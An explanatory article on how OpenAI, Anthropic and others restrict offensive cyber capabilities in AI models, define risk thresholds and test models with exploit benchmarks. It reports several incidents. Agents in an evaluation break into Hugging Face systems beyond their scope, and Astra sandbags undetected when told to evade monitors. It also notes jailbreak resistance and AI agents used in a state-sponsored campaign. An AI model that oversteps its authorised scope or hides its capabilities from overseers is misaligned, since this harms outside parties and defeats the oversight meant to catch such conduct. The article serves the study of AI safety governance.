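# How AI developers restrict cyber-attack capabilities and share them with trusted defenders

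## What is a dual-use cyber capability, and why would a developer withhold one?

A dual-use cyber capability is a computer security skill that serves both defence and attack, such as finding a flaw in a program or showing that an intruder could use it. In 2026 two leading AI developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), concluded that their newest models had become good enough at this work to need restrictions. They now withhold the strongest functions from ordinary users and offer them to security teams that have passed a check. OpenAI has also limited what its own staff may do with such a model before release.

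OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) acknowledged that defensive and offensive work often rely on the same knowledge and techniques.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose hospitals use a program called Ferry to send X-ray images to one another. Each file begins with a title and a number giving the title's length. The receiving server sets aside room for 200 characters, then copies in that number of characters without checking that they fit. A much longer title will spill into the neighbouring memory and overwrite whatever the program kept there. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should not allow. Ferry's maintainers, the people who look after its code, do not know about it, so there is no fix. Security workers call such a flaw a zero-day.

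An engineer at one of the hospitals could find the missing check by reading Ferry's code, or by sending the server thousands of malformed files until one crashes it. A thief after patient records would use the same methods, and both miss some flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for encoding and decoding video. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found it after automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. According to Anthropic, many flaws last that long because few people have the expertise to find them, and AI models have sharply reduced the expertise and money needed to do so.

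So far the engineer has only a crash, and many crashes are no use to an attacker. To learn whether this one is, she tries to build an exploit, which is working code or a series of steps that uses a vulnerability. Here that means shaping the long title so that the spill makes Ferry run commands she chooses. A working exploit also helps her report, because maintainers tend to receive more reports than they can handle, some of them false alarms, and a demonstration shows them how urgent hers is.

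Ferry may also run inside a sandbox, which limits what a program can access on its machine. An intruder who controlled only Ferry could then do little, so the engineer would need another flaw, perhaps in the operating system, to test whether anyone could reach the patient records. An exploit chain combines several vulnerabilities in this way. Chains matter most against hardened targets, which are systems with strong, current defences, such as an up-to-date browser. A single flaw is seldom enough to compromise them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, the company's model Astra built a chain that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer when the browser opened a web file.

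Up to this point the engineer and the thief have done the same work, and they may have written the same code. Either could type the same request into an AI model. The thief then wants an exploit that runs quietly and carries off data, while the engineer needs only a harmless demonstration on a test machine. But even a request for stealth can be legitimate, because organisations also employ red teams, specialists who simulate a whole attack to see whether anyone notices. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, observes that the restrictions on general-purpose models can block legitimate security work for this reason.

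The engineer then writes privately to Ferry's maintainers, attaches her exploit and says nothing in public until they have a fix, which is called coordinated disclosure. The thief tells nobody, or sells the exploit. Anthropic used coordinated disclosure for the flaws Mythos Preview found. For many that still awaited a fix, it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but Anthropic can later use it to prove what it knew and when.

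The maintainers add the missing length check and publish a patch. Somebody should then run the exploit again to confirm that the patch works, so the defender needs attack code a second time. The patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old version of Ferry with the new one, see which check was missing, and write an exploit for hospitals that have not yet updated. Although the flaw is no longer a zero-day, the danger to those hospitals may have increased. Models are getting better at writing exploits for publicly known flaws. OpenAI tested its models on flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine (the component that runs the code in web pages) that had become public between June and August 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got code of its choosing to run in 31.5% of attempts and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra,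 in 53.5%. OpenAI was testing its own products, and the results are for a browser engine, not hospital software.

A hospital remains vulnerable until it installs the patch, and each hospital has to do this separately. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organisations to identify and address vulnerabilities "within hours, not days". A hospital that cannot switch off its image server on a weekday will struggle to follow that advice.

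A model has already helped carry out most of this sequence on real software. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model it had trained for security work, to find two unknown flaws in V8 that formed a chain. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the flaws and reported them privately to Google, which issued a fix. The model also found over 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, and OpenAI was still working with partners to disclose and fix them when it published the account in August 2026.

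### Why developers restrict access

It is hard to build a model that can review code and write patches but cannot build exploits. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber skills to its general strength in coding and reasoning, so removing the attacking skill would probably damage the rest. Developers have mostly left the ability in place and tried to control who can use it. They train the model to decline certain requests, a behavior called refusal. They also add system-level safeguards, which are checks outside the model's own answer, such as a classifier (software that sorts requests or actions by risk) that blocks a request or stops a task. Under trusted access, they relax some of these restrictions for users they have vetted, or give them functions that nobody else gets. OpenAI conceded in its 2025 post that no system can guarantee to prevent all misuse without severely impairing defensive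 work.

The main argument for withholding a capability is that it gives defenders time. Anthropic predicted in April 2026 that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely. If the owners of important software get the model first, they can fix flaws in that software before this happens. The argument no longer holds if attackers already have something as good, such as an open-weight model, whose developer cannot control its use because anyone can download its parameters. The argument is also weaker if defenders find flaws faster than they can install fixes, and the backlog of operating-system flaws suggests that this is a real problem.

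Restrictions also hinder honest users. According to Infobae, OpenAI admits that the stricter default limits on GPT-6.2 delay some legitimate vulnerability research and make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra, even for permitted security tasks.

Developers also have a financial incentive to restrict access. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive security as a critical revenue stream, and Shao cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the year before. A company that calls its model too dangerous for the public and sells it to approved customers stands to gain from both the sales and the model's reputation. The claims of danger may still be true, but this incentive makes tests by outsiders more credible than the companies' own.

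### Misuse and unauthorised action

The restrictions address two dangers, which are easy to run together because both end with a break-in.

Misuse means that a person turns the model to a harmful purpose. The thief asks for a Ferry exploit, perhaps under the pretence of working for a hospital, or through an account that he has stolen from someone who does. This has already happened on a large scale. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, recalls Anthropic's disclosure in 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had directed AI agents at roughly 30 targets around the world, with the AI carrying out most of the tactical work. (An agent is a model that runs commands and uses tools over many steps with little supervision.)

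An AI agent can take unauthorised action even when nobody intends harm. Suppose the honest engineer tells an agent to prove the Ferry flaw on an isolated test copy. The agent gets stuck, finds a network connection that somebody forgot to close, and breaks into the maintainers' server to look for a solution, which nobody asked it to do. Something similar happened in July 2026, when agents taking ExploitGym, an OpenAI cyber evaluation, compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. AI researchers call it misalignment when a model pursues something other than what its developers or users intended.

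The two risks need different remedies. Checking the engineer's identity and employer helps a good deal against the thief, but it doesn't stop an agent from straying beyond its authorised scope. Developers can reduce that risk by isolating the machine, training the model to stay within scope, and monitoring it so that it can be halted partway. OpenAI notes that a model could act without authorisation inside the company as well as after release, so a developer cannot deal with this risk simply by choosing its customers well.

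When OpenAI expanded its trusted access programme, it said that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from both misuse and misalignment. The hospital engineer who has proved her good faith receives a model with fewer safeguards, but her good faith does not prevent the model from acting in ways she didn't intend. OpenAI also warned before Astra's release that its monitors might pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones with no obvious connection to security.

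### Three points at which to limit access

A developer can impose limits during training and internal testing, before any customer sees the model. At this stage, only an insider or someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, could misuse it. The model itself could already take unauthorised actions, because training and testing involve letting it act. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out from early results that Astra had reached its highest cyber risk level. The company therefore paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Those controls included isolated testing environments and restrictions on the network connections and tools the model could use.

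The next step is to release the model to trusted partners. Anthropic began doing this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to large technology and security companies and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, and said that Glasswing members would move into it. In OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, the Blue tier offers general models with reduced safeguards, and the Red tier offers models that OpenAI has trained for security work. Shao reports that Google has a counterpart, the Fairwind Program.

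In a general release, the developer opens the model to everyone but withholds its dangerous functions. The hospital engineer with an ordinary GPT-6 Astra account could ask it to review Ferry's code and write the patch. Judging by the limits that Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* described at launch, the model would decline to build the exploit, the step between review and patch where defence and attack are hardest to tell apart.

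A model does not have to go through all three stages, and it can be in two at once. Anthropic never planned to release Mythos Preview beyond its partners. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these two later releases share one underlying model, but Fable is available to all users with strong safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 to paying subscribers straight away, but at launch it limited reduced refusals on the Astra version to a small group within Daybreak Red.

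### From February to December 2026

Developers tie many of these decisions to capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, has two cybersecurity thresholds, High and, above it, Critical.

- February: OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that it treats as High in cybersecurity.
- 7 April: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and says that it does not plan to make the model generally available.
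- 1 September: OpenAI designates Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. Two days later it begins the general release, with the safeguards that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) sets out.
- 5 November: OpenAI introduces GPT-6 Cyber for a small group of approved customers. It rates the model Critical, where the previous Cyber model was High, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*
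- 9 November: Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.
- 17 November: OpenAI publishes the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. Both reach Critical, and both are available to paying subscribers.
- 1 December: The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have broken into its hardest simulated company network.

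The December result carries particular weight because it comes from outside the companies. AISI had planted no route into the network, and the models began without login credentials for it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes a statement in which AISI called its findings a floor for what the models can do. However, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The NCSC cautioned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today.

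## Where do the developers' frameworks draw the line?

OpenAI's current cybersecurity thresholds are in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), alongside thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. When it wrote them in April 2025, OpenAI said none of its models could pose a severe cyber risk, even without safeguards. The company aimed the framework at harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which is far more than an attack that closed one hospital for a week would cause.

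A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". One bottleneck is skilled labour, since a thief who wants to attack fifty programs like Ferry needs somebody who can find a usable flaw in each. OpenAI gives two ways a model could remove such bottlenecks. It could automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", which presumably means flaws that matter in a real attack.

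A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, when equipped with tools and working "without human intervention", it can find zero-days of "all severity levels" and write "functional" exploits for them, and can do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets when given "only a high level desired goal".

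OpenAI intends its High and Critical levels to cover different kinds of threat. At High, attacks that already happen become cheaper and more frequent, which could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. At Critical, the company expects a threat without clear precedent, in which one person acting alone could cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems.

### The two conditions for Critical

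If a model found the Ferry flaw and wrote a working exploit with no help, Ferry may well count as a critical system, since patients depend on it, but a server that never checks the length of a title is hardly hardened. An up-to-date browser is certainly hardened, but it may not be critical. OpenAI does not define "critical", and its mention of military and industrial systems suggests something closer to a power station. But power stations use browsers too, and a browser exploit may be the way in, so someone at OpenAI has to decide whether a browser counts.

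"Many" has no set number. OpenAI's published case for Astra rests largely on a browser and an operating system, which may not count as many. The other terms are clearer. "Functional" rules out a mere crash, and "real-world" rules out practice programs with planted flaws. "All severity levels" must at least include the worst flaws, which give an attacker complete control of a machine.

"Without human intervention" must refer to what happens after the run begins, because a person still has to install the tools and start it. The framework leaves open whether one hint in a three-day run would disqualify the result. When OpenAI announced that Astra had met the threshold, it paraphrased the condition as finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step". This is a weaker condition, because an expert could nudge the model twice a day without guiding each step. OpenAI also referred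 to "well-protected" systems instead of hardened critical ones. It printed the full definition in the same post, so the paraphrase is probably loose writing for a general audience, but repeating it often enough could weaken the threshold without any formal amendment.

The second condition concerns a complete attack, whereas a model can meet the first by building exploits without using them. "Get the patient records from this hospital group" would be a high-level goal, but a list of servers with advice to try the image server first would not. Many cases are harder to classify, such as a goal that comes with a network map or a stolen password. The attack must also be novel. OpenAI's examples use new zero-days or new methods of command and control, the channel through which an intruder directs compromised machines. A model that emptied a well-defended bank's accounts using only familiar techniques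 would therefore not meet this condition, however much damage it did.

Neither condition includes a success rate, a time limit or a budget, so it is unclear whether a model that succeeds once in a thousand expensive attempts would count. OpenAI's staff set score levels in advance for their automated tests, but they treat those scores as indications and decide on "the totality of available evidence". There is a decent argument for this, since a fixed score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, would have become an unreliable threshold for Critical. Astra scored 100% on the test, and OpenAI worried that the test material had leaked into the model's training.

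A year after the earlier framework, OpenAI restated both levels in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. The document sorts cyber capabilities into three tiers. The third repeats the Critical definition almost word for word and adds examples, such as self-directed campaigns and adaptation to a target's defences. The second resembles High but specifies that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Specifying who benefits is useful because a tool that only helps a state's own hackers work a little faster removes a less important bottleneck.

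An outside commentary on the 2025 revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also objected to the word "automating", because AI might become frightening by making human attackers far more productive, well before it automated their work. The definition introduces automation with "including", so a model that made every hacker ten times faster could count as removing a bottleneck, but OpenAI would have to choose to read it that way. Less than seventeen months after the revision, OpenAI declared that Astra had met the Critical threshold.

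### What each level triggers

The safeguards for the two levels differ most in when they apply. The High safeguards mainly restrict release, though some apply inside the company. The Critical safeguards apply during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| During development | Security controls at the High standard; safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level; sufficient safeguards while development continues |
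| Before release | Safeguards against misuse at the High standard | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |

To meet the High standard against misuse, OpenAI has to cover every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of three arguments: that users cannot get dangerous help from the model because it refuses and withstands jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat its refusals), that monitoring will catch abusers before they do too much damage, or that the people with access will not misuse the model. The third argument is the formal basis for trusted access. OpenAI says possible support for it includes identity checks, existing customer relationships and rules against banned users returning under new names.

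For a model that might act on its own, OpenAI may instead show that the model cannot carry out a harmful task alone, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that overseers would detect and stop it, or that the system around it leaves it no means of doing harm. The security controls protect the model from thieves and insiders. They include strict limits on which employees can access it, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, and regular outside audits.

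The framework presents most of these safeguards as examples, and the commentary on the revision criticized it for leaving unclear how much assurance would be enough. The standard depends heavily on what "sufficiently minimize" means, which OpenAI's own advisers decide in each case.

For Critical, the 2025 text lists no safeguards and only requires a halt until such a list exists. OpenAI filled part of this gap on 1 September 2026, in the post that designated Astra. It wrote that safeguards for such a model must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing zero-day exploits for hardened critical systems or attacking hardened targets from start to finish. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful unauthorised actions by the model, both during internal work and after release. OpenAI set no maximum failure rate for either aim, so an outsider cannot calculate whether Astra's safeguards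 pass. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether that amounts to robust prevention depends on how many of the remaining requests the classifiers and monitors catch.

### Common ideas without a common line

High and Critical are OpenAI's own categories, but the company drew on its rivals' work in writing the framework. It acknowledges that two of its main documents, the report on what a model can do and the report on whether the safeguards suffice, parallel Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed the five criteria OpenAI uses to decide which dangers need thresholds. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A danger is new if nobody could cause the same harm at the same scale or cost without advanced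 AI, for example with the tools of 2021.

The third and fifth criteria explain why much ordinary cybercrime falls outside the thresholds. Stealing one hospital's records does real damage, but OpenAI handles that through its general usage rules, while the framework covers models that could enable far greater harm.

A developer can also restrict a model without appealing to a threshold. Anthropic publicly justified holding back Mythos Preview by forecasting that such abilities would soon spread. That reasoning applies whether or not the model has crossed a threshold set in advance. It lets a company respond to a danger that its definitions missed, such as the hugely productive human attacker who worried OpenAI's critic. But a forecast doesn't commit the company to restricting later models. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone, an outsider relying on the forecast alone could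 have called the decision reckless but couldn't have accused the company of breaking a promise.

Developers therefore have to guess at one another's standards. OpenAI says it has to make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply anything comparable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on proposals by the company's leaders.

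### Treating a model as dangerous before the proof arrives

According to its governance framework, OpenAI has, as a precaution, treated models as having reached a new level when it could not rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence".

The practice in cybersecurity grew out of a rapid rise in test scores. In December, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had scored 27% in August on a capture-the-flag contest, in which players break into prepared systems. By November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%. OpenAI said it was now planning as though each new model could reach High, so when it released GPT-5.3-Codex two months later, it "treated" the model as High. Customers can tell from that wording which safeguards apply, but not whether the model really has the ability.

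Astra's case began the same way. After a few days of internal tests and some expert assessment, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical classification. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that this finding was preliminary and that Astra had not yet been classified as Critical. OpenAI took twenty-five more days to reach a firm conclusion and tightened its controls in the meantime.

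One reason for precaution is that the tests are inconclusive. A model that fails to build an exploit may later succeed with better tools or instructions, so OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. A high score on the automated tests does not establish a dangerous ability either, because they use proxies, though a low score can help rule one out. Only slower work by experts can establish that the ability exists, and the developer has to decide how to handle the model while that work is under way.

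A model might also deliberately underperform on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In adversarial tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that the model could sandbag without detection. OpenAI has not reported Astra doing this in the capability tests without being told to, but the finding makes a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. The 2025 framework already called for either a testing method that overcomes sandbagging or a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability.

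Wrongly treating a model as safe could also do more lasting harm than wrongly treating it as High. If OpenAI wrongly treats a model as High, the hospital engineer meets needless refusals until somebody corrects the error. If it wrongly treats the model as safe, the thief may obtain exploits that OpenAI cannot take back. The commentary on the 2025 revision argued for less concern, because small misuse would probably come to light before large misuse and a company can withdraw a model it serves from its own computers. That reasoning is fair for a gradual rise in fraud or theft, but less reassuring for a zero-day exploit in a power grid, where the first serious misuse might already be large.

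Even when precaution is justified, it makes the High label less informative. Once a company applies the label to every model it cannot show to be below the threshold, readers can no longer use it to tell a borderline model from one far above the threshold. A hospital's security chief who reads that a model is "treated as High" learns which restrictions apply but little about how worried to be.

### Can a company be held to rules it writes itself?

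OpenAI writes and interprets the thresholds, and can amend them. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. OpenAI brings in outside testers if suitable ones are available and it considers deeper testing warranted. The main formal check on the chief executive is the board's power to reverse a decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but can't reverse a decision on its own.

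OpenAI used its power to amend the framework in April 2025. It removed persuasion, saying that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would address it through other policies. (Help Net Security still listed persuasion among the framework's risk areas in August 2026.) OpenAI also dropped the levels below High because they had played no practical role. Some of its reasons are sensible, but nobody outside the company had to agree to the changes.

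The 2025 text also lets OpenAI lower its safeguard requirements, without rewriting the thresholds, if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the adjustment, remain more protective than the rival, and share information to support that claim. These conditions guard against a simple race to the bottom, but they still allow each developer to keep safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful one.

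The strongest promise in the framework, which applies at the Critical level, is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. That promise was tested in August 2026. On 7 August OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new controls and let other work continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down development", as its framework required, but the framework requires a halt. OpenAI did suspend some training for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face incident. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later it declared Astra Critical and, in the same post, judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

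On a strict reading, a company that treats doubtful cases as crossings should have stopped Astra's development on 7 August. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet reached a firm determination, or that the clause only requires it to specify safeguards, which it had begun to do that day. The second answer may well be correct on the wording, but it makes the halt clause much weaker than it sounds, because the company can end a halt by writing its own standard, as quickly as it likes, and then deciding that it has met that standard.

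OpenAI could have used the vague wording to avoid the Critical label, by arguing that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems or that an expert had helped too much. To its credit, it chose the reading that brought delay and stricter controls. Because it had published the definition, outsiders can also check the decision against the text. But general release began two days after the designation, so the choice was a smaller concession than it looks.

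OpenAI itself concluded that the framework needed work. In 2025 it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework to combine monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress. But when OpenAI designated Astra two weeks later, it linked the words "Preparedness Framework" to its announcement of the April 2025 version.

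OpenAI appears not to have published a revised framework by the end of November, though it has changed its practice. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should come before any further frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions). Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify this. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. These reviews may improve safety more than a better definition of Critical would, but until OpenAI writes them into its framework, it can drop them more easily than it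 could drop a threshold.

The law provides a modest check on changes to OpenAI's thresholds. OpenAI's governance framework serves as its safety document under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and, in summary form, under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI commits to publishing and justifying any material change to the framework within 30 days, so it cannot redefine the third cyber tier, which has the same wording as Critical, without disclosing the change. However, only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development. The governance framework lets the company approve continued development if it finds the remaining risk acceptable.

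On 30 November OpenAI offered a more ambitious reply. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, called for industry-wide thresholds, with developers proving that their safeguards suffice before they build anything more powerful. Common thresholds would remove the temptation for companies to set themselves lenient ones, since no company would lose ground by being careful. But the proposal would do little to settle where the line on cyber capabilities falls. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model, and OpenAI wants to base the measurement partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, not whether it can break into a browser. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity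 figures are hard to compare between laboratories, and InfoCom notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's because they come from internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

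## How do developers test whether a model has crossed the line?

Before OpenAI calls a model Critical, it needs evidence that the model meets one of two conditions. The model must be able to either develop zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help (the zero-day condition) or carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal (the whole-attack condition). Developers can't responsibly test either condition on live systems such as power stations, so they rely on indirect evidence. They run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set scoring method. For the strongest models, they also have experts watch the model work on real software for a day or more.

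### What the main tests ask of a model

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts the model at the point where the hospital engineer had a malformed file that crashed Ferry but did not yet know whether the crash was dangerous. Its 898 tasks come from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the V8 browser engine and 193 in the kernel, or core, of Linux. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to write an exploit that runs unauthorized code. As proof, the model must retrieve a secret string, known as a flag, hidden in the target, and it gets no partial credit. A second AI agent reads through the attempt to confirm that the exploit used the assigned flaw.

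With standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%). They captured more flags, 226 and 210 respectively, because they often got in through a different flaw. Those break-ins don't count towards the score, though they would be just as useful to an intruder.

The AI judge can also make mistakes. Human experts labelled 58 attempts, and a GPT-5.5 judge agreed with them on all 58, while a Claude Opus 4.6 judge twice accepted an exploit that used an unrelated flaw. Only a Claude judge graded Mythos Preview's attempts, so its count of 157 may be slightly too high.

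*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives models credit for partial progress towards a working exploit. It uses 41 known V8 flaws and defines 16 capabilities that a model can demonstrate on each, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. V8's normal defences stay on, and the model sees the maintainers' patch. Ordinary software, not an AI judge, checks each capability. In the original study, which allowed 300 rounds of thinking and tool use per flaw, Mythos Preview managed to run arbitrary code on 18 of the 41 flaws. Of eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 did so, on a single flaw, and only when the researchers ran it in OpenAI's own coding tool.

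Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery tests an earlier part of the engineer's work, finding the flaw. (CVE numbers identify publicly known flaws.) Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. With so many flaws, the gap is very unlikely to be luck. But models may have read about published flaws in training, and the rediscovery rate doesn't count false alarms, which take up a lot of maintainers' time.

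Breaking into a hospital group would take much more than one exploit. To test a longer attack, the UK's AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes an attack with 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. The network has about 20 machines, according to the news site The Decoder, and the model starts with a foothold inside it. AISI counts how many runs end with the model completing the whole attack and how many steps it reaches on average.

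### How OpenAI reached its decision on Astra

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the model gets five attempts at each flaw and earns full marks if at least one fully succeeds. A perfect score therefore means that Astra succeeded at least once on each of the 41 flaws, but not that it can do so reliably. A model that failed half its attempts would still be expected to get full marks on about 40 flaws.

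The suspected leak of test material into Astra's training, which researchers call contamination, means the score may also partly measure memory. In one task, Astra could not exploit the 2023 flaw it was given, but succeeded by using a different flaw it recalled from 2024. Remembering a known flaw would help a thief attack out-of-date software. It is much weaker evidence that Astra meets the zero-day condition, because there is no published information about a zero-day for a model to remember.

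OpenAI therefore built a replacement test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reported that Astra exploited these flaws to run code of its choosing much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain, though the test did not require this.

The 100% figure and the 31.5% that Infobae reported for browser flaws from those months count different things, so the drop between them doesn't show how much Astra had memorised. A model with a 31.5% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in five attempts about 85% of the time. The real share would be lower, because some flaws are harder than others, but a good part of the drop may come from the change in scoring.

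These tests all began with known flaws. To test the zero-day condition directly, OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating-system kernel, along with standard research tools, and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. Astra could use the web and direct up to 64 copies of itself. OpenAI's experts monitored the test for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

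After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit chain that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that the version under test lacked some of the public release's defences. They asked Astra to adapt the chain to the public release, which took another 12 hours. On the strictest reading, this request was human intervention, but it changed the target and gave no help with the method, so it probably shouldn't disqualify the result.

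In the kernel test, Astra took less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. An attacker would first need such an account. OpenAI said in its 1 September announcement that Astra had chained several flaws together, but in the system card two days later it said Astra had completed the exploit with a single flaw. The discrepancy doesn't affect the threshold, but outsiders can't resolve it because OpenAI is withholding the product names and details while systems may remain unpatched.

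OpenAI also commissioned tests from Irregular, a company that evaluates the offensive skills of AI models. One of Irregular's test suites, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, published by Irregular, reports that these targets have no planted flaws and no predefined way in. Astra solved 86 of the suite's 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

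| Evidence | Result for Astra | Bearing on the Critical definition |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | Indirect: the flaws were known and the model saw the patches |
| 20 recent V8 flaws | Well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol; found two zero-days | Zero-day condition, through the two discoveries |
| Expert-led browser test | Working chain against the official release after 41 hours | Zero-day condition |
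| Expert-led kernel test | Full control from an ordinary account within 12 hours | Zero-day condition |
| FrontierCyber | 86 of 226, none on fully hardened targets | Zero-day condition, but not its requirement of hardened targets |
| CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks | 9 of 10 scenarios solved at least once; 59% average success | Whole-attack condition, if the targets were hardened and the methods novel |

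OpenAI did not say which condition it had relied on, but the evidence for the zero-day condition is clearly stronger. The expert-led tests support "functional", "hardened" and, with the small reservation about the browser, "without human intervention". The evidence is weakest for "many". Astra also broke 10 of 22 targets in an internal test called Sandbox Bench, nearly all through zero-days, but OpenAI describes that software as only a first layer of defence. Irregular's result also weakens the case, though it is hard to say how far its testers disagree with OpenAI without knowing whether they defined "fully hardened" more strictly or gave Astra less time.

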